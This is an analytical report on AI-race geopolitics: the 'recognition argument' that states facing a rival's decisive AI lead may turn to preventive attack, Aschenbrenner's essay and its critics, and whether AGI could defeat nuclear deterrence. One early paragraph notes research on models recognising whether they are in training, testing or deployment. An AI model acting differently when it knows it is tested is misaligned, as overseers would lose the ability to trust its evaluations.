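# Situational awareness in the AI race: whether a state that sees a rival nearing a decisive lead will act aggressively

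## What "situational awareness" means for a state in an AI race

Some writers on AI strategy argue that a government may turn to sabotage, ultimatums or war if it believes a rival is about to gain a decisive lead in artificial intelligence. Most of them have the United States and China in mind, though the claim applies to any pair of states.

Suppose that an intelligence service tells its government that a rival's AI systems now do most of its AI research. The systems propose experiments, write the code, run the tests and choose what to try next, while a small human staff watches. The service expects a new generation of systems within weeks and cannot say what they will be able to do. The government has about that long to decide whether to do nothing, speed up its own programme, ask for talks, try to steal the rival's work, sabotage the rival's data centres, or threaten to bomb them. If the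 view examined here is right, a government that understands its position will probably choose something near the end of that list. Such actions are "crisis behaviour", a term that here covers ultimatums, mobilisation, sabotage, seizure and attack, but not ordinary competition.

The claim depends on what it means for a government to understand its position. One name for this is "situational awareness", though writers on AI and war seldom use it as a technical term. They more often write about perception, governments "waking up", or shifts in power. "Situational awareness" also has several other uses, which are easy to confuse.

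### Four uses of the phrase

The standard definition of situational awareness in human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, comes from Mica Endsley. In 1995 she defined it as perceiving the elements of an environment, comprehending their meaning and projecting their likely future status, according to *Situational Awareness*, a reference page from IEEE, a professional body for engineers. A fighter pilot has it when he sees a dot on a screen, recognises it as a hostile aircraft and expects it to turn towards him.

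Military planners use "situational awareness" to mean knowledge of the operating environment. *Under The Nuclear Shadow*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes strategic situational awareness as the ability to characterise that environment, detect and respond to threats, and tell real attacks from false alarms. During the Cold War this meant radars, satellites and hydrophones that watched from a distance. Hersman and Stadler (2019), in *When Is More Actually Less?*, explain that strategists thought these systems stabilising because they detected attacks rather than trying to predict them. Newer sensors can enter a rival's airspace, waters or computer networks, and a rival that finds them may be unable to tell surveillance from the first step of an attack. In table-top exercises that CSIS ran, policymakers and academics hesitated to use such tools for this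 reason, even though this meant knowing less in a crisis. They also tended to distrust information from unfamiliar technology.

A third use comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, had situational awareness, and that the US government would "wake from its slumber" later. On his account, these people correctly see where AI is heading because they trusted trend lines. This is almost entirely projection, Endsley's last step. The term also implies that the forecast is true, since nobody can be aware of something that isn't true. Yet Aschenbrenner allows that it "remains to be seen" whether these people are right about the next few years.

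This report uses "situational awareness" to describe states, whereas in machine learning the phrase describes a model. *Taken out of context* (2023) counts a model as situationally aware if it is aware that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), warn against confusing this property with awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense. Researchers still dispute how far current models have it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence as conflicted, partly because a model that recognises a public test may just have memorised it.

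A state's situational awareness is how well its government understands where the state and its rivals stand in AI and what is likely to happen next. A confident government may still understand this poorly.

### Seeing, understanding and projecting

Endsley's three levels also apply to a government, but a government divides among several offices the work that a pilot does alone. An intelligence agency may gather the data, a panel of scientists may interpret them, and a president or a party committee decides. What one office knows may not reach the next.

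At the level of perception, the government sees data such as how many advanced chips the rival has, how much electricity its data centres draw, how its models score on tests, and whether its laboratories have stopped publishing. Even seeing this data is harder than it was in earlier arms races. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that current assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate.

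Comprehension means working out what the data mean for national power. Ministers would have to ask whether automated research changes the military balance or only the balance of trade. The next step, projection, means judging whether progress will speed up, how long the rival will stay ahead, and what it will do with its lead.

A government can have the first level without the other two. The cabinet in the opening case might read the report only as a sign that the rival's software firms have become more productive. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction, because they have no experience of it and no concrete evidence for it. They consider this complacency dangerous because states may also underestimate the risk of losing control of AI, but they think it may make preventive war less likely. Governments can also err in the opposite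 direction, by making confident projections from bad data. Two states may draw different conclusions about the balance of power from the same evidence, and each may enter a war thinking it has a good chance of winning.

Some critics of Endsley's concept have called it circular because it explains an operator's bad response by his loss of situational awareness, then infers that loss from the bad response. Anyone who applies the concept to states risks the same circularity. If a government's calm is enough to classify it as not yet aware, then nothing governments do can count against the claim that awareness leads to aggression. Testing the claim requires evidence of what a government knew other than its behaviour, such as its internal assessments or what its officials told each other at the time.

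### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. A single AGI system could draft a contract, debug a program and plan a supply convoy about as well as professionals do. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. For instance, it could design in a week a missile defence that would take national laboratories decades.

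An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress caused by AI systems improving AI. It is one way AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence. If one generation of systems took twelve months to build, the next six, the next three, and so on, every later generation would arrive within a year of the first, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on never exceeds twelve. Physical limits would eventually stop the halving, but nobody knows at what point. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI engineers. They also report the sceptics' reply that even the most brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. On the timing of AGI, they cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, and they add that estimates have fallen swiftly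 in recent years.

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough to let one actor dominate all others, whether or not it intends to. A state would have one if, say, it could find and destroy every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher before any of them fired. Others use similar terms: Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write of a "strategic monopoly" on power in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), and Katzke and Futerman of a decisive military advantage in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Nobody has settled what such an advantage would consist of. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes racing for one, lists among its open questions whether destroying nuclear and AI arsenals would be enough, and whether a state could get the same result without violence, through superhuman persuasion or economic weight.

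A preventive attack is force used now to stop an expected later shift in power. For example, a state might destroy a half-built data centre because of what the AI trained there might make possible in three years. A pre-emptive attack is force used because a state believes its enemy is about to attack, as when it fires on missiles it has just seen the enemy fuelling. The AI case is mainly about prevention. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war to deny its advantages to a rival or to secure them for themselves. Usage in the field is loose, however. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic model, uses "Preemption" for a situation in which both states race, without necessarily attacking each other, because each fears the other's first-mover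 advantage.

In a security dilemma, one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe. Hersman and Stadler give the example of a state that sends unmanned undersea vehicles to watch a rival's nuclear submarines. The rival may fear for its deterrent and escalate in response. An AI programme that a government began purely for defence could alarm its neighbours in the same way.

### The argument in five premises

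The recognition argument is that a state which sees a rival nearing a decisive AI lead will turn to crisis behaviour. In these terms, the argument has five premises.

1. A lead threshold exists: there is a point past which the state that is behind could neither catch up nor defend itself.
2. The state behind recognises that its rival is near that point.
3. It reads the rival's lead as a mortal threat, and not merely as a loss of wealth or standing.
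4. It prefers attacking to waiting.
5. It has an attack that could work.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who thought each premise 70 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the conclusion at about 17 per cent. War could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to escalate into war, which could happen even if no government had judged how near a lead threshold was.

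Critics of the argument reject different parts of it. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that AI would neutralise a nuclear deterrent, because even a superintelligence would struggle against countermeasures. Others hold that espionage would make any lead short-lived. Both objections concern the lead threshold. Another objection concerns the preference for attack, which rests largely on the commitment problem, the inability of a rising state to bind itself not to exploit its future strength. It is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues take this objection seriously but do not think it conclusive. They note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if the other side's AI were evidently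 undergoing an intelligence explosion. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a writer who has worked on the question with colleagues at RAND, argues that no workable attack exists, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

Whether a lead threshold exists and whether an attack would work depend on technology and weapons, but a government acts on what it believes about them. It could go to war over a threshold that does not exist, or do nothing while a rival crosses a real one. Better situational awareness can therefore make an attack more or less likely. If there is no threshold, a well-informed government has less reason to attack than a poorly informed one. The common assumption that "waking up" makes a state more dangerous holds only if the rival's lead is a real threat.

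### Three kinds of threshold

Writers use "threshold" for three different things and often slide from one to another.

A capability threshold is a level that an AI system reaches, such as the ability to do most AI research. Two states can both pass it. A lead threshold is a certain size of gap between them. *The Manhattan Trap* stresses this difference, arguing that advantage is "necessarily relative" and that superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. Katzke and Futerman add that a state might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from leading in its development. A belief threshold is the point at which leaders are sure enough of the danger to act.

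These can happen months apart. Suppose the rival automates its AI research in March and the state behind reaches the same capability threshold in May. At the old pace of progress, a two-month gap might hardly matter. But if automated research ran ten times faster, the rival would make twenty months' worth of progress in those two months, and the gap might be large enough to matter militarily. The government behind might learn of this only in June, or a false report might have convinced it in January, before anything had happened.

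*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* separates some of these quantities. Its model has one variable for the capability gap between the two states and another for the harm from a catastrophe caused by uncontrolled superintelligence. A state pauses when the harm it perceives outweighs its expected gain from racing. Two governments facing the same gap can therefore choose differently if they hold different beliefs about the danger.

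*Superintelligence Strategy* makes the shift from capability to lead to belief easier to see. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang first describe a capability: superintelligence could fast-track all future military innovation. They then describe a lead, comparing a nation with "sole possession" of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Finally, they turn to belief, saying that some leaders faced with this prospect may take preventive action. Each step is plausible, but none follows from the one before. A state may reach superintelligence with a rival close behind, or be far ahead without anyone abroad being sure of it.

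*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says there is no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack, and doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The government in the opening case has learned about a capability from its intelligence service, but it still has to work out how large the rival's lead is, whether a lead of that size would be decisive, and how sure it must be before it acts.

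## Aschenbrenner's essay and the charge that it creates the danger it describes

The intelligence service in the opening case saw the danger coming. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether real intelligence services would see it coming, and how governments would respond to a warning. Ten years later, Leopold Aschenbrenner turned similar ideas into a forecast with dates, in which governments recognize AI's importance, take charge of its development and may end up at war. Some of his critics agree that such a world would be dangerous but think essays like his help create it.

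### Bostrom's early version

Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any domestic project they thought was close to a takeoff, his term for the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence. A powerful state might also try to get hold of a foreign project by espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or conquest. If it couldn't, it might destroy the project, "especially if the host country lacks an effective deterrent". The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is unclear whether either would destroy the other's project.

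He also explained how a short lead could become a decisive one. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. A rival that starts six months later will still be three months short of that turning point when the leader finishes. Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century technology races, including those for the atomic bomb and human spaceflight, and estimated that the gap between first and second ranged from one to sixty months, so a six-month lead would not be unusual.

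In 2014 he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for promising AI projects, but he thought they would probably start once prestigious scientists believed superintelligence might be close. Tracking a few well-funded leaders would be fairly easy, but enforcing a ban would be much harder because AI research needed only a personal computer and a secret project could pass for ordinary software development.

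The remark about personal computers no longer fits the leading projects. Aschenbrenner expects the largest training cluster to need 100 gigawatts by about 2030. Over a year it would use 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of the electricity the United States produced annually when he wrote. A rival would be very unlikely to miss the power stations, though it might still misjudge what the cluster could do.

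Bostrom still thought a "total intelligence failure" was possible. Some breakthroughs are hard to forecast, and respectable officials might avoid a subject they associated with hype or charlatans. Leaders might also ignore good intelligence. The physicist Leó Szilard had to persuade Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Roosevelt still doubted that the bomb would work when the Manhattan Project had reached full scale, but he funded it anyway. A government may therefore mobilise as insurance, long before it is convinced that the technology will work.

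Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, finds Bostrom's picture politically naive, especially because it assumes that technology firms are separate from the national security infrastructure. If Carrigan is right, a state may not become aware of AI progress all at once. Its defence ministry, as a customer, could know a good deal about a laboratory's work years before the cabinet took any interest.

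### The argument of *Situational Awareness*

In an essay published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner argues that a small group of people already see what is coming and that events will convince everyone else. He predicts that AI will begin to automate software engineering, that companies will reach valuations of $10 trillion, and that there will eventually be a frightening demonstration, such as a system that helps a novice make a bioweapon. Scientists, executives and officials will then, he expects, agree that AGI is near.

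He expects the same signs to alert the Chinese Communist Party. American export controls on chips don't reassure him, because he thinks China could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacks. He considers American laboratories so insecure that China could take their secrets with little effort.

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He thinks a start-up could not protect it from Chinese intelligence and could not be trusted to command it. He therefore expects the US government to step in with what he calls "The Project". The government could do this without nationalising the laboratories, through an arrangement like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress might provide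 trillions of dollars for chips and power.

Finally, Aschenbrenner argues that the danger depends on the size of the American lead. With a lead of two months, the United States would fear China's intelligence explosion too much to slow its own, and both countries would keep producing weapons that upset deterrence. With a lead of two years, it could use six months of that lead to make its systems safe. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal. China and other adversaries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. In return, they would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not interfere in their affairs.

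Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty before that point "fanciful". If a lead of a few months could be decisive, each side would be tempted to break the treaty in secret and would expect the other to do the same.

### What the essay says about war

Aschenbrenner takes the risk of war seriously but never gives a probability for it. In his introduction, he describes an all-out race with China as the lucky outcome and an all-out war as the unlucky one. Later he sees "a real chance" that the last stage of the race will take place during a world war. He also notes that some observers expect China to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, which is about when he expects AGI.

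Aschenbrenner writes that, at least at first, the incentives for first strikes "will be tremendous". In a footnote, he explains that several states will be racing towards superintelligence, with limited time before one of them pulls away for good. The others will have a strong incentive to disable that state's "superintelligence clusters" before it can use them to develop something like an impenetrable missile defence. The footnote contains most of the recognition argument: a lead threshold, rivals who see a state approaching it, and a reason to attack now rather than later. He does not explain there how the attack would succeed.

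Aschenbrenner returns to such attacks in passing. He writes that the government would have to protect data centres against sabotage "or outright attack", and that whoever ran The Project would have to fend off all-out attacks by China. The deal he proposes is meant partly to avoid last-ditch Chinese military attempts at sabotage. He also believes superintelligence could let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they were used. He does not propose that the United States bomb Chinese data centres, and he does not ask whether the American nuclear arsenal would deter China from bombing American ones.

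### Does awareness lead governments to mobilise?

Aschenbrenner relies mainly on two precedents for the claim that governments will mobilise once they understand. At the end of February 2020, as he remembers it, almost nobody in authority took Covid seriously, yet within a few weeks the United States had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. Mobilisation for the atomic bomb took longer. Einstein's letter of 1939 led only to a committee, and Enrico Fermi waited months to receive $6,000 for his research. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the Americans did not begin a full-scale effort until December.

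Both precedents support his view that governments act late and then on a large scale, but they provide much less evidence about aggression. Covid threatened every country, and governments spent the money on their own hospitals, workers and firms. The United States began its full-scale bomb effort in the month it entered the Second World War, but it entered the war for other reasons. In both cases, the warning also proved correct and the government eventually listened. A proper test would include warnings that governments never acted on.

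### Does a large lead calm the contest?

Aschenbrenner's main text and his footnote describe opposite reactions. In the text, China negotiates because it knows it has lost, while in the footnote, states attack because one of them is about to gain a permanent lead. In both, a state has recognised its rival's lead and can still respond to it.

Suppose the United States begins an intelligence explosion in January 2028, reaches superintelligence a year later, and has a working defence against Chinese missiles in January 2030. China, two years behind, realises in mid-2028 that it cannot catch up. For the next eighteen months, it knows that it will lose but can still destroy American cities. Washington would offer its deal during this period, when a desperate attack would also make the most sense. If the American lead were only two months, China could hope to close it by effort or theft and would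 have less reason to risk an attack. A long lead may give engineers time for safety work but also make war more likely.

A deal might still be better for China than a nuclear war. But Chinese leaders would have to believe that the United States would keep its promise after 2030, when nobody could force it to. Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty between near-equals because the temptation to break it would be too great, but he doesn't explain why a victorious United States would be less tempted.

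Bostrom's book describes two occasions when the United States offered to give up or share a strategic advantage and the Soviet Union was not persuaded. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed under the Baruch Plan to give up its monopoly and place nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin refused because he saw that the other members could outvote him. At Reykjavík in 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share the missile defences he planned to build. Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him, since the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. The Soviet Union did not attack in either case, but it could expect to build its own bomb in 1946 and had a large nuclear arsenal in 1986. In the situation that Aschenbrenner imagines, the state behind could not count on either catching up or deterring the leader.

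*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply published soon after the essay, adds a dilemma. The United States could rule out such a war only if it became able to defeat China's nuclear deterrent before China knew it was anywhere near doing so. Given the size of The Project, that seems unlikely unless China had no situational awareness at all. But if China had none, it would not be racing, and much of the case for racing against it would disappear. The reply also raises the more hopeful possibility that, if each side expected the other to respond with force, both would conclude that neither could win and agree not to build superintelligence.

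### The essay and Washington

On 19 November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. The report contained 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on US government technology. In the first, the Commission asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, and proposed a role for the Pentagon in the programme. The Washington Times (2024) summarised the aim as building AI that surpasses anything China has created.

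The Commission may not have got the idea from Aschenbrenner. His essay was widely read, and Ivanka Trump shared it on social media, but an American commission that wanted a crash programme would probably have thought of the Manhattan Project on its own. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended the recommendation with an older argument, that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power.

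The Commission called for a race because of a general sense of competition, without a rival on the verge of victory. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes its report as calling the United States and China "neck and neck" in critical technologies, with the leader varying by technology. This is some evidence that alarm leads officials to propose mobilisation, but the Commission can only advise, and it advised a faster American programme, which is not crisis behaviour.

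Aschenbrenner's dates allow a partial check on his forecasts. He expected Washington to be considering whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027. The Commission recommended one about two years earlier than that. Action has been slower. He expected The Project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. As of October 2026, that period has just begun, and the leading American laboratories are still private companies that deal with the White House largely through voluntary commitments.

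He also warned that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. That period ended in June 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, since a successful theft may never become public.

The central forecast could become just as hard to judge. If a close contracting relationship counts as The Project, two people could look at the same contracts in 2028 and disagree about whether The Project exists. The more specific details are better tests: a merger of the laboratories, a few hundred core researchers at a secure site, and trillions of dollars from Congress. If none of these has happened by the end of 2028, the forecast will have failed in any useful sense. Even if the forecast proves entirely correct, that would show only that the United States mobilised, not whether a rival attacks when it sees The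 Project running.

### The securitisation critique

Aschenbrenner says his main claim, that The Project will come whether anyone likes it or not, is descriptive. *Against Aschenbrenner* denies this and argues that the essay promotes a way of thinking that makes the dangerous world it describes more likely.

The argument draws on securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. According to the theory, an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something, usually a nation, and the relevant audience agrees. Governments can then take measures that would otherwise be unacceptable. Whether an issue is treated this way does not depend on the number of deaths it causes. Nobody would expect a country to bomb a power station just across its border because the air pollution killed ten of its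 citizens a year, but if a missile from the same place killed five, bombing the launch site would be a serious option.

In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Nathan Sears applied the theory to threats to all of humanity. He examined ten cases, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. In each, some people described a danger to humanity that called for restraint by everyone, while others described a danger to the nation that called for strength. Where the great powers adopted the national view, they generally failed to deal with the common threat. They did better on the ozone hole and, at least in part, on biological weapons and nuclear proliferation.

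According to the reply, the essay belongs firmly on the national side. It mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. "Existential" appears seven times, but it clearly refers to AI's danger to the human species only once. Three of the other uses concern the race with China.

According to this charge, once officials accept that the nation's survival depends on being first, they stop considering a pause or a joint international project, because either would look like surrender. Money flows into the national programme and brings AGI closer, and the rival sees this and concludes that its own survival is at stake. The race may begin even if the rival was never competing. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and during the Cold War American officials believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

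This also makes it harder to carry out the plan to use part of a two-year lead for safety. The government would have built The Project because it believed that any delay could be fatal. At the most dangerous moment, the same officials would have to abandon that belief and accept a six-month delay.

The charge is weakest on funding. The reply suggests that AGI may cost so much that nobody will build it soon unless governments treat it as a matter of survival. But Aschenbrenner expects growing revenue from AI products to draw trillions of dollars of investment into chips and data centres, and private firms have paid for most of the build-out so far. If that continues, AGI could arrive at about the same time even if no official ever read his essay.

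### Naming a danger and creating one

The obvious reply to the critique is that naming a real danger does not create it. Szilard did not make nuclear fission possible by warning about it. If superintelligence would let one state disarm another, that would be true however people discussed it. Keeping quiet would also be risky, since an unprepared government might learn of the danger in the middle of an intelligence explosion, after its laboratories' secrets had been stolen. One participant in the debate over *Against Aschenbrenner* objected that Aschenbrenner's essay makes empirical claims, and that anyone who thinks they are false should say why.

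This reply works for the first premise of the recognition argument but not for all five. An essay cannot create a lead threshold, but an influential essay could convince a government that its rival is near the threshold, or that a race is the only response. The critique argues that governments should instead recognise AI itself as a danger to everyone, and that they might then cooperate.

Sears's cases cannot settle the dispute. Nuclear weapons promised a military advantage, unlike the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and governments may take the national view of exactly those technologies that promise one. If so, the danger would explain the language, and changing the language would achieve little.

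The order of events inside governments would be better evidence. If officials became alarmed after classified tests or intelligence reports, and argued from those in their internal papers, that would support Aschenbrenner's claim that his account is descriptive. The critique would gain support if the alarm followed essays and speeches while the technical assessments stayed the same. The timing of the Commission's recommendation fits the critique slightly better, because it came about two years before Aschenbrenner thought the technology would force the question on Washington, but a single advisory report is weak evidence.

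Chinese records would tell us more. If they showed that Beijing began a crash programme because its own scientists had measured what the new systems could do, it would probably have done so without American talk of a Manhattan Project. If they cited the Commission's report, or the essay, as proof that the United States was seeking domination, the critics would have found the mechanism they describe. Historians may have to wait decades for these records. Until then, the most useful comparison is between periods when official language about AI changed sharply but the two countries' known capabilities did not. If military planning, secrecy and spending followed the language in those periods, then the way people describe the race has an effect of its own.

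## The lead threshold: when an advantage in AI would become decisive

The first premise of the recognition argument is that past the lead threshold, the state behind could neither catch up nor defend itself. But a state that cannot catch up can sometimes still defend itself. North Korea has no prospect of catching up with the United States in wealth or weapons, yet its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. Evidence that one country's AI will keep pulling ahead therefore supports only the claim that the other state could not catch up.

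### What the threshold might be

Writers have proposed at least four events as the threshold: the automation of AI research, AGI, the start of an intelligence explosion, and the ability to disarm a nuclear rival. Many expect these to come in quick succession, but they depend on different things and could happen years apart.

AI research could be automated well before AGI, because a system that can write code, run experiments and interpret the results might still be poor at other tasks, such as planning a supply convoy. Neither automated research nor AGI would necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Automated researchers still need chips for their experiments, and if chips are scarce, or if each improvement is harder to find than the last, research may speed up for a while and then level off. Disarming a nuclear rival would also require building satellites, sensors and missiles, not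 just having better ideas.

Suppose a laboratory automates its research in 2028 and reaches AGI in 2030, and its government then needs until 2037 to build a working missile defence. A rival that treats 2028 as the threshold has almost no time to respond, while one that treats 2037 as the threshold has most of a decade to build new missiles, negotiate, or steal the technology. The order isn't fixed either, since an AI that is superhuman only at hacking might disable an enemy's communications before anybody has AGI.

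The choice of threshold already affects policy advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. *On the Geopolitics of AGI* (Mitre and Predd) calls the threshold for AGI itself "unknown, potentially unknowable".

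Some writers also require a decisive advantage to last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. This is much more than the ability to win a war. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 but could not sustain its monopoly.

### The case for a decisive lead

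*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out why some expect the first state with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower all others. They expect the leading laboratory's lead to grow through an intelligence explosion, in which progress no longer depends on how many good human researchers the laboratory can hire. If chips or electricity run short, its AI systems may be able to design more efficient chips.

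The same systems could then work on weapons. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow it. A century of progress took armies from the cavalry of 1914 to the armed drones of 2014. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the AI researchers who took part gave at least even odds that technological development would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

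Amadori and colleagues list weapons that might result, including drone swarms, new pathogens and systems that make battlefield information untrustworthy. Most of these would not protect an attacker from nuclear retaliation. The premise depends much more on cyberattacks that disable the enemy's nuclear forces and defences that stop its missiles, both of which are also on their list.

An attacker could combine a first strike with a defence, so that neither had to be perfect. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that truly effective missile defence would let a state strike first without fear of retribution, even if some enemy weapons survived. Suppose the enemy has 300 warheads and the strike destroys 90 per cent of them, leaving thirty. If the defence has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, it has only about a 21 per cent chance of stopping all thirty. To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping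 them all, it would need about a 99.8 per cent chance of stopping each one. This calculation assumes that the interceptions are independent, but in practice a single flaw could let all thirty through.

Finally, the leading state would use its advantage. It could use threats or force to make every other country end its AI programme, so that nobody ever caught up.

### Wonder weapons

A weapon might tip the balance without doing all of this. Mitre (2025) begins his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, with what he calls wonder weapons. Drawing on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, he says AGI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon that would give a large advantage to whoever had it first. He asks the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could match a million programmers, each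 as good as the top 1 per cent of humans.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", in which an AI finds and exploits weaknesses in the enemy's cyberdefences so well that the enemy cannot strike back through cyberspace. Nuclear strategists use "splendid first strike" for an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. The cyber version prevents only a cyber response, so a nuclear-armed victim could still reply with missiles. Mitre says such a weapon could upset the military balance in key regions, spread to other actors and speed up the race. These effects would matter a great deal to Taiwan or Japan, but they fall well short of one state dominating the rest.

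Weisiger (2025) observes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that no cyberattack has yet caused the general collapse of a society that people once feared, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use all it had. An AI might do much better than Russian hackers, and Weisiger agrees that cyberspace is where AGI could most plausibly outperform humans by a wide margin. But he does not think this would necessarily leave the enemy defenceless.

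### Why nuclear forces might survive

James Fearon explains why he doubts that AGI threatens nuclear deterrence in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side could usually win a war between great powers. But a nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks this problem would remain even if AGI made the United States much richer and its army much better.

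To escape nuclear retaliation, the leading state would need either a strike that eliminated its rival's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of hardware would have to work on the first attempt, since nobody can test such an attack in the real world. An AGI might estimate a high chance of success, but its government would have no good way to check the estimate.

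Meanwhile, the other state could add decoys, isolate its control systems from outside networks and give its commanders printed code tables. If new sensors made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could hide their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. If missile defences became perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the enemy's country along drug-trafficking routes. States have already responded to lesser threats with similar countermeasures. Fearon notes that worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop.

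*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, models a nuclear standoff in which the case for a first strike depends heavily on the attacker's confidence of success. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a fixed cost. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize has to be worth about 20 when the attacker is 99 per cent sure of success, about 122 at 90 per cent, and 1,020 at 50 per cent. An attacker that knows only that its chances are between 90 and 99 per cent therefore can't tell whether to strike for a prize worth between 20 and 122.

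The paper does not apply this reasoning to AGI. It assumes that whoever gets a controllable AGI first will dominate the other side in every domain, and concludes that no credible threat of retaliation would remain. Fearon disputes this claim. The model can show what states would do if AGI cancelled nuclear deterrence, but it gives no reason to expect that AGI would cancel it.

Fearon complains that some writers assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, which leaves no conceivable defence. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the worst problems in that case. He also concedes that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed if the target's forces stayed as they are, and that states might take dangerous steps to restore their deterrent. For instance, bombs hidden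 in foreign cities would deter an attack but create a constant risk of accident or theft.

### Whether defenders could adapt in time

Many of these countermeasures are slow to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that states generally take a very long time to modify the systems their strategic defence depends on. If AI sped up science enough, a state might be unable to keep those systems ahead of an adversary's new ways of defeating them. The paper also acknowledges that constant innovation might preserve the ability to retaliate, while causing a destabilising arms race.

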